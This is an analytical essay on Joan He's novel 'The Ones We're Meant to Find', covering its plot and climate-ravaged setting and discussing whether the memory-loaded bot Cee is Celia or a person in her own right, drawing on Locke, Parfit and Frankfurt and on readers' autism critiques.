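# Joan He's "The Ones We're Meant to Find": copied memories and personhood in a climate-ravaged future

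## The story and its world

*The Ones We're Meant to Find* is a young adult science fiction novel by the American writer Joan He. Roaring Brook Press published it on 4 May 2021, two years after her first book, a fantasy. Its chapters alternate between two young women. Cee lives alone on an island and remembers almost nothing except that she has a sister, Kay, whom she has to find. Kasey Mizuhara, a sixteen-year-old scientist, lives in a city in the sky, and her elder sister Celia has vanished at sea. Cee is a robot (the novel's word is "bot") that Kasey built and gave Celia's memories, though for more than half the book she seems to be Celia herself. Her chapters take place about a thousand years after Kasey's. What follows reveals the whole plot.

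### Where the book came from

Joan He told Conway (2021), in *Capturing the Intricacies of Climate Change, Sisterhood, A Decaying World*, that the novel began with a dream in which a girl swam down to the seabed to look for something, or perhaps somebody. She wrote the first draft in 2017, while she was at university and still looking for a publisher for her first novel. Reed, who interviewed her for the book-box company OwlCrate, reports that she started the draft in the summer before her final year and finished it two months later. Revision took much longer. She told Publishers Weekly that she rewrote a lot of Kasey's story and then had to fit it back around Cee's.

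To work out what the girl in the dream was looking for, Joan He went back to the dystopias she had read as a teenager, such as *The Hunger Games*, *Divergent* and *Legend*. She describes the device they share most fully in Grid's *Philadelphia novelist Joan He previews her second novel*. The heroine is formidable enough to bring down a dictatorship, so the author makes readers warm to her by giving her a younger sibling to protect, even if the sibling matters only in one early scene. Joan He kept the elder sister who searches but changed the younger one. Kasey drives much of the action, and in *MacKids Spotlight*, an interview on the publisher's site MacKids School & Library, Joan He calls her a sister who does not need saving. That is not quite true of the finished plot, where Kasey lies asleep under the sea until a rescuer she built for the purpose wakes her.

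Joan He told Grid that the book's twist needed a world on the edge of ending. She chose climate change because she wanted a cause that readers could easily imagine and that would not take over the story, as zombies would have.

### The eco-cities

The second chapter gives the history of this future in two paragraphs. As seas rose, architects found that they could build cities in the sky, provided that residents consumed far less than people were used to. Most people refused those terms and stayed on land. Then came wildfires, hurricanes and monsoons, along with earthquakes that decades of deep-crust mining had made stronger. The disasters broke open chemical factories and nuclear plants, spreading poisons over land and sea. Joan He writes that opinion "flipped overnight", and everyone now wanted a place in the cities that most had rejected.

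The eight cities cannot hold everyone, according to Plugged In's *The Ones We're Meant to Find*, a review for Christian parents, so people are admitted by rank. Publishers Weekly's *The Ones We're Meant to Find* (2021) quotes the novel's explanation that officials calculate rank from the "planetary impact" of a person's behaviour and that of the person's ancestors. A family whose ancestors polluted heavily may therefore be refused entry. Rank still matters inside the cities, where it is displayed above each person's head in public places. Kasey's rank is 2. The blog Books, Bones & Buffy could not tell whether that put her near the top or at the very bottom, but Plugged In places the Mizuharas at the top because of their mother's environmental work.

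Residents of an eco-city eat, sleep and exercise in person. They do nearly everything else as holograms, which the novel calls holoing, while their bodies lie in stasis pods, capsules that keep a body inactive and monitor it. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, residents must spend at least a third of their lives in the pods. In the second chapter, Kasey gives a party where the guests log in and the drinks are code. She hides behind the kitchen island, and when she has had enough she logs out and opens her eyes in the dark of her pod. It is a quarter past midnight, and 36.2% of the city's residents are still holoing. Kasey thinks the arrangement is fair, but Celia hated it.

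The Intraface, a computer inside the brain, makes holoing possible. It sends thoughts as speech, reads lips to produce captions, tracks the pulse and runs apps, including a conversation aid whose rapid tips mostly make Kasey dizzy. Joan He told a reader on Goodreads' *Joan He* that she pictures it as a smartphone screen in the mind's eye. The plot depends on the fact that the Intraface also captures memories, so a record of someone's life can exist outside that person's head, and on the fact that a skilled enough hacker can remove the Intraface.

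### What happens, in order

The earliest important event is a plane crash that killed the Mizuhara sisters' mother and the parents of a boy named Actinium, whom an aunt then raised. Kasey noticed that she felt almost nothing after her mother's death.

Before the novel opens, Kasey also committed a crime, and the authorities banned her from science for it. According to the Publishers Weekly review, she broke an international law. The blogger garik16 (2021), in *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review*, writes that she broke ethical rules to try to make herself feel as other people do. Neither reviewer describes the experiment, and the reviewer at Books, Bones & Buffy found the novel's own explanation, which comes late, unsatisfying. The law on bots is even less clear. garik16 mentions "odd ethical codes" that hamper the people trying to save the world, but does not list them. Neither review confirms that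 Kasey's crime involved bots, though that would be a natural guess given what she goes on to build, and neither sets out what a maker of bots may not do.

Celia kept slipping out of the city to swim in the real sea. The water held a lethal poison, and Plugged In reports that the authorities, including her father, had covered this up. She had Actinium, by now a hacker, remove her Intraface, then took a boat out and did not come back. Readers on the book review site The StoryGraph list cancer and terminal illness among the content warnings, which suggests that the poison was already killing her when she left. One reader there, jessicaludden, quotes a line in which Celia takes the blame, "I chose to live the way I wanted to live." Kasey comes to disagree, because other people had poisoned the water.

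Kasey's chapters begin three months after her sister Celia disappears. Kasey assumes that Celia is dead but sets out to retrace her last steps anyway. The trail leads to Actinium and to the memories in Celia's abandoned Intraface. (Reactor's *The Brilliant, Sublime Ache of The Ones We're Meant to Find* (2021) mistakenly swaps the names here, with Kasey missing and Cee searching.) Kasey and Actinium learn about the swims and the poison and become allies, and a strong attraction develops between them.

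The alliance rests on shared anger, but Actinium's goes further than hers. A reader who signs as cc explains his reasoning in Goodreads' *Questions About The Ones We're Meant to Find*. People who posed as guardians of the planet had hidden massive pollution and sent faulty instruments to the lower castes, so those people could not measure what they were breathing. The supposed guardians also kept families down for their ancestors' sins while committing the same sins themselves. Actinium believes his own family would still be alive if there were no selfish people, and he concludes that having no humans at all would be better than risking more selfish ones.

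Kasey channels her anger differently, into a plan called Operation Reset. Humanity will spend a thousand years in stasis pods on the sea floor, the time she thinks the Earth needs to become habitable again. A bot will then wake Kasey, and she will wake everyone else. Eco-city residents already spend a third of their lives in stasis pods. Joan He hints at the plan early, when Kasey, stuck for small talk at her party, tells a stranger that the entire human population would fit into a cube of one cubic kilometre. Joan He told Grid that this was among the few facts she looked up.

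Kasey argues publicly that people must give up their freedom now so that their descendants, or rather they themselves, can have it later. jessicaludden quotes a line to the effect that "Life is a right" and freedom only a privilege. cc, on Goodreads, thinks this position wins general agreement because it is halfway between Celia's love of liberty and Actinium's contempt for people. Kasey does not hold it steadily. According to cannibalgender, another StoryGraph reviewer, her views slide for a while towards ecofascism, the belief that nature's good justifies getting rid of people. Actinium never turns back from such views, and by the end he has committed murder and taken steps to ensure that the sleepers he considers selfish never wake. He and Kasey part as enemies with a wager on the outcome: "We'll see who wins, in a millennium."

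Operation Reset's obvious weak point is that everything depends on the bot. Kasey first planned on generic machines, jessicaludden reports, and then made one with Celia's memories. In another line jessicaludden quotes, the reason is that the job called for "a person powered by the need to be needed", who would carry the mission through "to termination". Kasey was betting that her sister's love for her would still work as a motive after a thousand years in a different body. annavdn, who liked the book less, adds that Kasey programmed in a command, "Find me", and that the bot's purpose is to discover whether humans can live on Earth again. The two tasks fit together if Cee's life on the surface is the test, though annavdn does not put it that way. annavdn also writes that Celia has been dead for only "several years", which cannot be right if the plan ran its course.

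Cee wakes on an island, colour-blind and with almost no memories, and spends three years there. She lives in a shack by the shore and wears the moth-eaten sweaters of its vanished owner, whom she knows only as M.M. Her companion is U-me, a small wheeled bot that can define words and rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" but cannot answer a direct question. Every other night she dreams of swimming to her sister, and lately she has been sleepwalking to the water. She repeatedly climbs a ridge to reach a scrapheap in the forest, where she finds the parts of a boat one at a time, apparently all from the same vessel. She names the boat Hubert. In the first chapter she digs out the last piece, a propeller, and cuts her hand on it.

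The voyage fails. Back on the island, she finds a boy on the beach who remembers no more than she does, and he immediately tries to kill her. She names him Hero and falls in love with him. He attacks her again, and according to annavdn, she ties him up and kills him, but he revives. Hero is also a bot, and his purpose is to stop her. Neither annavdn nor jessicaludden says who made him, but Actinium is by far the most likely candidate, given his sabotage and parting wager.

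Cee then learns what she is and recovers Celia's memories. She also learns that Kasey does not regard her as a sister, which annavdn found simply cruel. According to cannibalgender, Cee comes close to killing Kasey at one point. Hero is programmed to prevent the rescue, so he kills himself to let Cee decide without him. As most of these readers understand it, she decides to wake Kasey, which will end Cee's own life.

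The biggest gap in readers' accounts is why saving Kasey should cost Cee her life. The best clue is the phrase "mission to termination", which most likely means that Kasey built a bot that would stop once its work was done. Alternatively, the journey to the sea floor might destroy Cee. Joan He told Grid that she looked up how seawater affects different materials, but that research would apply to the pods as well as the bot. The rescue itself doesn't seem to happen on the page either. cc calls the ending open and infers Cee's choice from a last memory of Celia, which Cee seems to have invented because it dates from after the Intraface was removed. jessicaludden writes only that Cee "seems" to choose to save Kasey. When asked on Goodreads what happens to the characters, Joan He replied that the one question she could settle was whether there would be a sequel, and there won't be.

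### What the reader learns, and when

The book tells these events out of order. It opens with Cee and alternates between her chapters, in the first person and present tense, and Kasey's, in the third person and past tense. A reader notes in LibraryThing's *The Ones We're Meant to Find* that Cee's chapters are numbered with tally marks and Kasey's with ordinary numerals. The timelines don't match, because Celia has been gone for three months and Cee has been on her island for three years. But a reader would naturally assume the two stories are simultaneous, since Kasey has lost a sister at sea and Cee has washed up without her memory.

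Joan He told Publishers Weekly that she knew the twist before she began writing, and the first two chapters hint at it. Cee calls her boat, her bot and her imagined sister "love", and when Kasey hallucinates Celia at the party, Celia calls Kasey "love" as well. Cee also dreams of a home in the sky. When the propeller cuts her, she takes the grey liquid on the blade for blood, but she cannot tell its real colour because everything looks grey to her.

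The answer arrives about 60% of the way through, according to both garik16 and melaniereadsbooks. It comes in pieces, over chapters that jessicaludden found much shorter than the earlier ones, and it changes how the opening pages read. In the first chapter, Cee stands at the edge of a flooded pool, hears the water calling her name, and finds her feet already moving. This looks like the effect of grief or too long alone on a first reading, but a reader who returns to it after the reveal will recognise Kasey's command.

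## What Cee is, and whether she is Celia

At the start of the book, garik16 took Cee to be "somehow" Celia, even though the timelines didn't match. The reveal that Cee is a bot doesn't quite refute that guess, because she remembers Celia's life and might still be Celia in some sense that doesn't require Celia's body. Looking at what else in the novel has a mind, or seems to, helps in judging whether she is.

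### U-me, sleepers and bots

U-me is the simplest case. Cee found the bot in the cupboard under M.M.'s sink, in need of sunlight, and hoped it could tell her where she came from, but Joan He describes it as "a mash-up of a dictionary and a questionnaire rating scale". U-me does keep some track of events, since it strongly agrees when Cee says that U-me hid the house key.

On the way to the scrapheap in the first chapter, U-me rolls over a beetle and crushes it. Cee flinches, because the island has so little life on it, and says "Heartless." U-me treats the word as a request and gives two definitions, "without feeling" and "cruel". Cee offers another, literally having no heart, and U-me rates it "Neutral." Cee asks whether U-me is neutral about the definition or about not having a heart. U-me's fans whir, and Cee apologises for asking.

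Nobody could tell whether U-me had some attitude to its own heartlessness or merely found the definition neither right nor wrong, because it would produce the same word either way. Cee is easier to read, because she flinches before she speaks. Soon afterwards she feels her heart pounding behind her ribs, though anyone rereading the scene will wonder what is really behind them. She may have no more of a heart than U-me has, but she does have feelings, and annavdn reports that the bot can feel emotions and pursue happiness.

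U-me sometimes does more than a dictionary would. It objects, unprompted, to Cee's choice of footholds on the ridge, and later brings her a sweater decorated with pugs just before she sets sail. This could be concern. But Cee is a poor guide to which things have minds, since she also chats to her boat, Hubert, and at sea scolds it for never defining her swear words.

Hero is much more like Cee. He talks, cooks and falls in love, and readers' accounts don't mention any human whose memories he carries. So a bot in this world can apparently have a human-like mind without being a copy of anyone, which means the fact that Cee has a mind isn't evidence that it is Celia's.

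Two other cases, virtual visits and long stasis, are simpler than they look. At Kasey's virtual party, a boy claps a hand on her shoulder and another guest remarks on how real it all feels, but Kasey's mind never goes to the party because her brain stays in the stasis pod. The sleepers of Operation Reset presumably go centuries without thinking, but each one's own brain is preserved. Whoever wakes in Kasey's pod will therefore be Kasey on almost any theory of personal identity, whereas Cee has no preserved brain connecting her to Celia.

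### What Kasey copied

Science fiction usually imagines an upload as a machine taking over or reproducing a whole mind, with its character, skills and habits of feeling as well as its memories. Cee isn't clearly an upload in this sense, because the Intraface captures memories and nothing in the opening chapters suggests that it captures the rest. Her first days don't look like the arrival of a whole mind either. She woke on the shore "naked as a newborn", took a day to stop shivering and needed a week to remember her name. Other memories returned only after that, including memories of colours she could no longer see.

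This isn't decisive, because a damaged upload might wake in the same state. Cee also has more from Celia than a list of events. She swears by "Joules", as one of Celia's former boyfriends does at Kasey's party, and she calls everyone "love", as Celia did. According to annavdn, she tries the names Dmitri and Tristan on the boy from the beach before settling on Hero. Dmitri and Tristan are two of Celia's boyfriends, whom Kasey cannot tell apart in the second chapter, and Cee seems to remember their names but not them.

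Colour roughly separates what Cee inherited from what is her own. Her dreams of her sister are vivid, while her three years on the island are entirely grey.

Accounts differ on where Cee's memories came from, but Celia's Intraface is a much more likely source than her brain. Kasey had access to the Intraface, and three months after Celia disappeared, nobody had found a body from which to take a brain. jessicaludden also wonders how Cee can remember something that happened after the Intraface was removed, which is only a puzzle if the Intraface supplied the memories. annavdn, however, writes that Kasey put "part of Cee/Celia's real brain into the bot". If true, that would matter a great deal, because some philosophers hold that a person goes where her brain goes. But annavdn may have been using "brain" loosely for the computer inside it.

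### Does a person go where her memories go?

The case for saying that Cee is Celia is short:

1. A person continues where her memories continue.
2. Cee has Celia's memories.
3. So Cee is Celia.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the first has obvious appeal. Michael Berry, who reviewed the novel for the parents' guide Common Sense Media, suggests that families ask, "Who would you be without your memories?" Many people would answer that they'd be nobody, or somebody else.

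The English philosopher John Locke gave this idea its classic form in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same self at different times and places, and he held that a person extends back as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the consciousness of the prince's past life with it. The result would be the same person as the prince, though still the same man as the cobbler, since by "man" Locke meant the living body. On Locke's view, Cee could therefore be Celia even though Kasey manufactured her body.

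Locke's account gives strange results on the island, though. For her first week Cee can't remember her own name, so by his test she can hardly be Celia. She then becomes Celia as some memories return, and less so as the amnesia she lists among her problems "worsens by the day". After the reveal she recovers Celia's memories and is Celia again. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised a similar difficulty in 1785. In his example, an old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and when he was that officer he remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

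Later defenders of Locke solved this problem by accepting overlapping chains of memory. The general needn't remember the flogging if he remembers being someone who remembered it. On this view, Cee could forget a good deal and still be Celia, if a recording can be a link in the chain.

Duplication is harder to repair. Suppose Kasey had loaded Celia's memories into two bots, Cee and a twin called Dee, and left them on separate islands. Both remember climbing down a white ladder from the sky to the sea. By the first premise, both are Celia. But if each is the same person as Celia, they must be the same person as each other, and they aren't, because Dee could drown while Cee went on hunting for boat parts. This scenario is plausible, since jessicaludden mentions generic bots, in the plural, in Kasey's original plan, and Kasey could presumably load the same recording into more than one of them.

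One could amend the premise to say that a person continues where her memories continue, as long as they continue in only one place. Then Cee would be Celia only as long as Dee did not exist. Kasey could stop Cee from being Celia by switching on a machine on another island, without touching Cee or letting her know. It is hard to believe that whether Cee is Celia could depend on that.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a machine scans a man on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars, but damages the original's heart, leaving him a few days to live, which he can spend talking to his replica. Celia was probably dying when she sailed, and if Kasey had built the bot in time, Celia could similarly have talked to someone who had her childhood memories. She would surely not have concluded that she was both people. Celia actually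 died before Cee woke, but that doesn't make Cee Celia, because Celia's death changed nothing about Cee.

So the first premise is false as it stands. Parfit accepted that identity can't branch, but he thought that what matters in survival is the psychological links that normally come with identity, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character, rather than identity itself. A person can have those links to two people at once, and Parfit allowed them to have any cause, including a recording. On his view, Celia could have had most of what is worth wanting in survival even though nobody on the island is Celia. But she would have needed a good enough copy, and that depends on the second premise.

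### What Cee remembers

Parfit proposed that two stages of a life are strongly connected when they share at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. In her first week, Cee falls far short of this threshold. Even after three years, all she remembers of her sister in the first chapter is a flash of sequins, a shriek of laughter, a smile stained by a cherry ice pop, joined hands and the ladder. Some of these details may belong to Celia rather than Kasey, since Kasey imagines Celia wearing sequins to a party, and shrieking doesn't sound much like Kasey. A moment later Cee looks into the pool and sees Kay, who tells her that she is only seeing herself.

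The gaps in Cee's memories may be deliberate. A reader on the novel's Goodreads page lists memory erasure among this world's technologies, so Kasey could have left things out, though a thousand years of decay would also explain the gaps. The emphasis of the memories is suspicious too. Cee is certain that she and her sister were close, but jessicaludden, who could compare Kasey's chapters, decided that they weren't especially close and that Kasey seemed more loving in Cee's memories than in her own thoughts. One would expect this difference if Kasey had chosen the memories to give Cee a motive.

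Recovering the memories closes some of this distance but perhaps not all of it. A reader in BookishFirst's *Hooking story of the strength of sisterly bonds* complains that Celia's memories give a lot of information but "it feels like you don't really know all of her". The complaint is about characterisation, but it is also a fair description of what a recording of someone's experiences would leave out.

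Cee's need to find her sister fills her days, but it cannot be a memory, because Celia was the one who left and she knew where Kasey was. The need either came from Kasey's command or developed in Cee.

The last scene Cee recalls is the most doubtful. It takes place after Actinium removed the Intraface, and jessicaludden cannot decide whether it happened or whether Cee's mind made it up to push her through the mission. Philosophers who defend memory accounts use the term quasi-memory to avoid assuming that whoever remembers an experience must be the person who had it. Cee has an accurate quasi-memory of an event if she seems to remember it, somebody did experience it, and that experience caused her impression in the right way. Her image of the ladder can meet these conditions, with Celia as the person who had the experience and the Intraface as the cause. The last scene could not have reached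 Cee through the Intraface, so even if Celia did what Cee pictures, Cee would be right only by luck.

The first chapter may contain another example. When Cee dwells on the day at the ladder, she sees waves carrying off a boat and hears a whispered apology. If that is Celia's final voyage, the Intraface was already gone, and the image shows the boat from outside even though Celia was on it.

Kasey could also have composed the last scene from what Actinium told her, or annavdn could be right about the brain, which would explain the late memory. Readers' accounts can't rule out either explanation. One false memory wouldn't stop Cee from being Celia, since people often misremember their own lives, but Cee has no way to tell which of her memories are false. Kasey deliberately made one mind remember as its own what another had done, a danger Locke had recognized. He could not rule it out, and he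 trusted God's goodness to prevent it where someone's happiness or misery was at stake.

### Cee's answer and Kasey's

Cee does not claim to be Celia. According to annavdn, she keeps the name Cee after she learns the truth and uses "Celia" for the human. This matters on Locke's theory because he thought that a person accepts her past actions as her own and holds herself answerable for them, and Cee remembers Celia's actions but does not accept them as hers.

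The separation between Cee and Celia isn't complete. annavdn calls Celia "the human version" of Cee, and jessicaludden thinks that when Cee finally chooses, she chooses herself "as in Celia", giving the dead sister a purpose. jessicaludden also quotes a first-person line, presumably Cee's, that "no matter what I choose, I will lose a part of me". Joan He told Chou (2021), in *Five Questions for Author Joan He*, that neither heroine really changes and that both come to accept who they were all along. For Cee, that means someone who cares for the people she loves. Joan He doesn't specify in that answer whether "all along" goes back three years or a thousand.

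Kasey is firmer and tells Cee that they aren't sisters, so annavdn asks why Kasey gave Cee the memories at all. One answer, suggested by the duplication argument, is that the memories can make Cee love Kasey without making her Celia, and Kasey needed that love for the mission. If Kasey had believed that the bot was her sister, she could have switched it on and stopped grieving. mgdoherty objects that Cee never gets to confront Kasey, which seems to contradict annavdn. Both can be right if Kasey's words reach Cee through a recording or a recovered memory, since Kasey is asleep and cannot hear a reply.

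In Publishers Weekly's *Q & A with Joan He*, the novelist agrees with Kasey that what makes people human is in their minds and not necessarily in their biology, though she says she was thinking about sisterhood while writing, not the philosophy of bots. That view may make Cee human, but it doesn't make her a particular human such as Celia.

### Hero gets up again

Death is permanent for a human. Hero's body evidently stopped when Cee killed him and then started again, so either he wasn't dead or a bot's death can be undone.

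Whether he is still the same Hero depends on how he came back, which annavdn doesn't explain. If his mind stayed in his body while the body repaired itself, he is the same Hero after an interruption, like a sleeper leaving stasis. If something reloaded him from a copy kept elsewhere, the problem of Cee and Dee returns, because the same copy could have gone into a second body while the first lay on the floor. Either way, a bot dies for good only if someone destroys whatever holds its mind or if nothing ever restarts it, so Hero's later suicide must meet one of these conditions to be permanent.

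The same doubt applies to Cee. A wave crushes Hubert more than a week out from shore, and she next appears back on the island. The current may have carried her there, or she may have drowned and restarted without knowing it.

After Cee dies at the end of the mission, someone could load Celia's recording, if it survived, into a new bot. That bot would wake remembering the ladder and the cherry ice pop and longing for her sister. But she would not remember Hero, the beetle, or building Hubert, so she would not be Cee, just as Cee was not Celia.

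## Who counts as a person

If Cee isn't Celia, Kasey doesn't automatically owe Cee what she owed her sister. Cee then matters morally only if she matters for her own sake. The word "human" is confusing here because people use it for a biological species, for the traits typical of that species, and for anyone whose life and choices matter morally. Cee may be a person in the moral sense without belonging to the species. Kasey, who is biologically human, often doubts that she is human in any other way.

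### The case for Cee

Kasey believes that the mind, not the body, makes someone human, and Joan He agrees. He told Publishers Weekly that after writing the book she watched *Westworld*, a television series about robots in a theme park, and loved how human they were. If Kasey is right, Cee is a person because she has the mind of one: she feels things, wants to be happy and thinks about what she is doing with her life. Kasey therefore wronged her by making her only as a tool.

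The twist supports Kasey's premise. Through the first half of the book, a reader who takes Cee for a human girl has no doubt that her life matters. When she is revealed to be a bot, her hunger, dread and longing are unchanged. Anyone who thinks her life then stops mattering has to explain why the grey liquid makes a difference.

Cee narrates her own chapters, and Joan He stipulates that she has an inner life. This makes it hard to argue that the reader was wrong about Cee because only living brains feel, or that her chapters are just longer versions of U-me's definitions. The same objection would be a serious worry about a real machine, since anyone who met one would have only its words and behaviour to go on. Because Cee's inner life is stipulated, the novel is no evidence that a machine could feel, but it is useful for working out what would follow if one did.

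Cee also has attitudes to her own desires. She keeps sleepwalking to the water, so she locks the door at night. She wants to reach her sister, Kay, but she doesn't want that desire to control her while she is asleep. During the day, when the need to find Kay overwhelms her, she makes herself think about Hubert. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that such attitudes separate persons from other creatures that have desires. A dog may want to run into the sea, but it has no view about which of its desires it should act on.

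Another charge is that Kasey made Cee only as a tool. People use one another all the time, as passengers use a bus driver, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant objected only to treating a person merely as a means. Kasey did give Cee the capacity to be happy, and annavdn thinks this is why Cee came to want autonomy. But that capacity may have been part of what made Cee useful. emily_mh, a reader who disliked how far Cee's happiness "spiked" through physical intimacy with Hero, expected Kasey to have programmed for the steadier happiness that comes from emotional connection. If Kasey needed a happy bot to show that people could live well on Earth again, then she was using Cee's happiness as a test result.

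Kasey could also offer the weak defence that Cee would never have existed without the mission, and that three years of life, some of it with Hero, are better than none. Parents who had a child in order to harvest her heart could say the same if she had enjoyed her life until then.

### The Coles Humanness Scale

SF Encyclopedia's *He, Joan* (2023) counts the difficulty of defining a human being among the things that cloud the sisters' reunion. The novel includes one attempt at a definition, a list of traits called the Coles Humanness Scale. It comes up while Kasey is hiding at her own party. When a guest named Yvone begs her to talk about anything, Kasey offers a fact about the volume of the human population, and Yvone laughs. Kasey can't tell whether she has made a joke, but she approves of jokes because humour is "a core trait" on the scale. She is treating the conversation as an experiment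 and thinks it is going badly. A little earlier, she watched the dancers as if they were zoo animals, though she felt more like an alien or a ghost than a human visitor.

Cee would presumably score well, since she jokes constantly, even with a boat. In the two chapters, Joan He also uses software terms to describe Kasey, who is human, and bodily details to describe Cee, who is a bot. Kasey's mind has "flatlined, deleting all opinions" when Yvone speaks to her, and the request to talk about anything strikes her as "Insufficient parameters." Cee has goose bumps, cracking knees and an empty stomach.

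A list of typical traits is a poor test of who counts as a person. Kasey gets a laugh without meaning to. SILVERTONGUE, the conversation aid in her Intraface, criticizes her for repeating herself, and if she followed its tips smoothly, she would seem more human without feeling any different. Someone with no sense of humour would still be a person. Humour is at best one sign of a mind, and the same chapter has better ones. Kasey hallucinates her sister, her heart races, and she clutches the kitchen island to stay upright. After logging out, she judges that guilt is irrational and wishes she felt less of it. That is a desire about her own feelings, so she passes Frankfurt's test as clearly as Cee does.

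A line that jessicaludden copied from the book offers a different standard: "We are as real as we believe ourselves to be." By this standard, Cee could still count as a person after learning what she is, because she could go on believing in herself. But Kasey, who is less confident of her own standing, would count for less than Cee, the bot she built.

### Inside Cee, outside Kasey

Cee narrates her chapters in the first person, while Kasey's are in the third, and this affects whom readers care about. Joan He intended this. She told JeanBookNerd (2021) that Cee meets more of young adult fiction's criteria for a worthy main character, and that Kasey is her polar opposite "for a reason". Cee's first-person narration follows from that character type, since so many dystopian heroines narrate their own stories.

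Joan He told Conway that she also wrote Kasey in the third person because Kasey would have wanted some distance from the reader, and nobody is entitled to Kasey's deepest thoughts. Even Kasey sometimes can't tell how she feels when she is too aware of how she ought to feel. Joan He was repeatedly tempted to make Kasey more sarcastic and opinionated, but decided each time that this would be untrue to her.

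The contrast between the sisters raises, on a small scale, a question Joan He described to Grid. Does someone deserve more happiness, more life or more of our care "just because we see ourselves more in them"? She was thinking of the many people her readers will never identify with or even notice, who suffer most from problems such as climate change.

Some readers preferred Kasey, although the book's design would predict a preference for Cee. One BookishFirst reviewer, in *loved it!*, enjoyed Cee and her chapters significantly more than Kasey's. But another, in *Please Read This*, "absolutely adored" Kasey and added Cee in brackets, and a third, catecrabb, found Kasey's character the most gripping thing in the book. mgdoherty would have preferred the first person for both sisters, because the third person made it too easy for Kasey to hide things.

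Joan He's question also weakens any argument for Cee that relies on her charm. If likability shouldn't affect how much Kasey counts, it shouldn't affect how much Cee counts either. Readers can be fond of things that aren't people, as many are of Hubert, a boat. Cee's claim has to rest on the fact that she can suffer and has plans of her own, and it would be just as strong if she were dull.

### The objection from autistic readers

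The comparison between the sisters hurt some readers. cannibalgender, who is autistic, recognised Kasey as autistic from her social difficulties, muted emotions and goal-driven, black-and-white thinking, though the novel never gives her a diagnosis. In this reader's view, the book repeatedly contrasts a passionate robot who seems human with a biological human who seems not to be because she is autistic. The book left cannibalgender feeling "less of a person". The reviewer blames the combination of how other characters treat Kasey, how she thinks of herself, and how Cee justifies almost killing her. The reviewer also calls the portrayal outdated and based on "Theory of Mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel, which an influential 1980s theory held that autistic people lack.

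On The StoryGraph, talonsontypewriters warns of internalised ableism because Kasey regards the way she experiences emotion as wrong and inhuman. Another reviewer, annavdn, objects to the cliché of the autistic character who is also a prodigy.

mgdoherty read the same character with relief. This reader is alexithymic, which means having difficulty in recognising one's own feelings, and also took Kasey to be neurodivergent, although Kasey reports that she examined her own brain and found nothing notable. In this reading Kasey loves Celia a great deal, in a way that looks different from other people's love, and her fear for her sister leaks out even as she tries to reject it. What mgdoherty valued most was her growing determination to live her life even if she is different.

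Joan He's account of her intentions is closer to mgdoherty's. She told Conway that as a teenager she would have wanted to be like Cee but was much closer to Kasey, and that she hoped to show there is space in books for both. Still, when JeanBookNerd asked which of her characters she would introduce to one from another book, she chose Kasey because Kasey is aware of "missing something" that changes how people react to her. An autistic reader could understandably find that idea in the novel and be hurt by it.

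The second chapter partly supports Kasey's defenders. It stays close to her point of view, so the thought that she isn't quite human is hers and needn't be the author's. She and Yvone also misunderstand each other at the party. Yvone mistakes a plain fact for a joke and complains to Kasey about the party's strange host, who is Kasey herself. The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that much of what people consider an autistic deficit is a mutual failure of this kind.

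But Kasey's growth is limited, because she has stopped being ashamed of her anger but still calls it inhuman. In a line that jessicaludden quotes, she is tired of hiding parts of herself, "however inhuman", from people. cannibalgender's complaint seems right to that extent. The argument that minds make persons never casts doubt on Kasey's personhood, since she plainly has a mind, but a reader who has heard all her life that she is like a robot may find little comfort in a novel where the robot is better at being human than Kasey is.

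### Is the last choice Cee's own?

By the end, Cee knows that Kasey planted Cee's wish to find her. Hero has destroyed himself to leave Cee free, and she apparently gives up her own life to wake Kasey. The conversation that gives the book its title is about whether this is really her decision. Cee says that she and her companion aren't stars, and that they get to choose where they go and whom they find. The other speaker, who must be Hero because nobody else on the island can hold a conversation, doubts that either of them came there by choice. He adds, as outsidestar quotes him, "I think we have even less choice over the ones we're meant to find."

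For Cee and Hero, the "meant" in the title refers to design, though the word usually suggests fate. Kasey intended Cee to find her, and whoever built Hero intended him to find Cee. Maya Gittelman, who reviewed the novel for Reactor, lists the line between destiny and design among the questions it raises.

There is a good case that Hero is right. Actinium tells Kasey, in a passage collected in Goodreads' *Joan's Quotes*, that "most choices are made before you reach the edge." Cee's choice was arguably made a thousand years before, when Kasey gave her a command and the memories that would make her want to obey it. The American philosopher Alfred Mele described a similar case in 2006. A goddess who can predict everything assembles an embryo, atom by atom, so that the man it grows into will do one particular thing thirty years later. He thinks it over as anyone would and then does it. Many people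 feel that the act is more the goddess's than his.

Hero's sacrifice doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. It removes the machine that someone built to prevent the rescue, but Kasey's command to carry out the rescue remains. Cee also has to decide just after losing him, possibly influenced by a last memory of Celia that her mind invented to push her on.

On the other hand, Kasey could not be sure what Cee would do. She was betting on a sister's love, and her wager with Actinium would have been pointless if she had known the result. More importantly, Cee could hardly have made what outsidestar describes as an "initial decision to damn everyone out of spite" if the command simply controlled her.

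Cee's final decision looks different from her sleepwalking, though a sceptic might say that the command wins in both cases and only needed time. When her feet carry her to the rim of the pool in the first chapter, she is alarmed and slaps her own cheeks. At the end, according to jessicaludden, she reaches a decision by considering what Celia lived for.

Nobody chooses the causes of their love. Celia didn't choose to have a little sister, and jessicaludden doubts that anyone finds a true self without outside forces. A more reasonable test is whether Cee stands by her love once she knows where it came from. Joan He told Chou that Cee wonders throughout the book whether her wish for companionship is superficial, and whether goals independent of other people would be better. Cee keeps the wish in the end. Kasey may also have shaped the mind that Cee uses to question it, but Cee's judgment now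 also draws on her experiences with Hero and her three years of building a boat, which Kasey didn't supply.

Hero is the better evidence that a bot can escape its purpose. His maker built him to stop the rescue, but his last act clears the way for it. Perhaps he could defy his programming outright, or perhaps he couldn't trust himself to and shut himself down while he still could, much as Cee locks the door to keep herself from walking out. jessicaludden thinks he earned his name. Cee's choice does seem to be her own in the way that most human choices are, but she had no say in what she would lose by making it.

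### Kasey's principle and Kasey's bot

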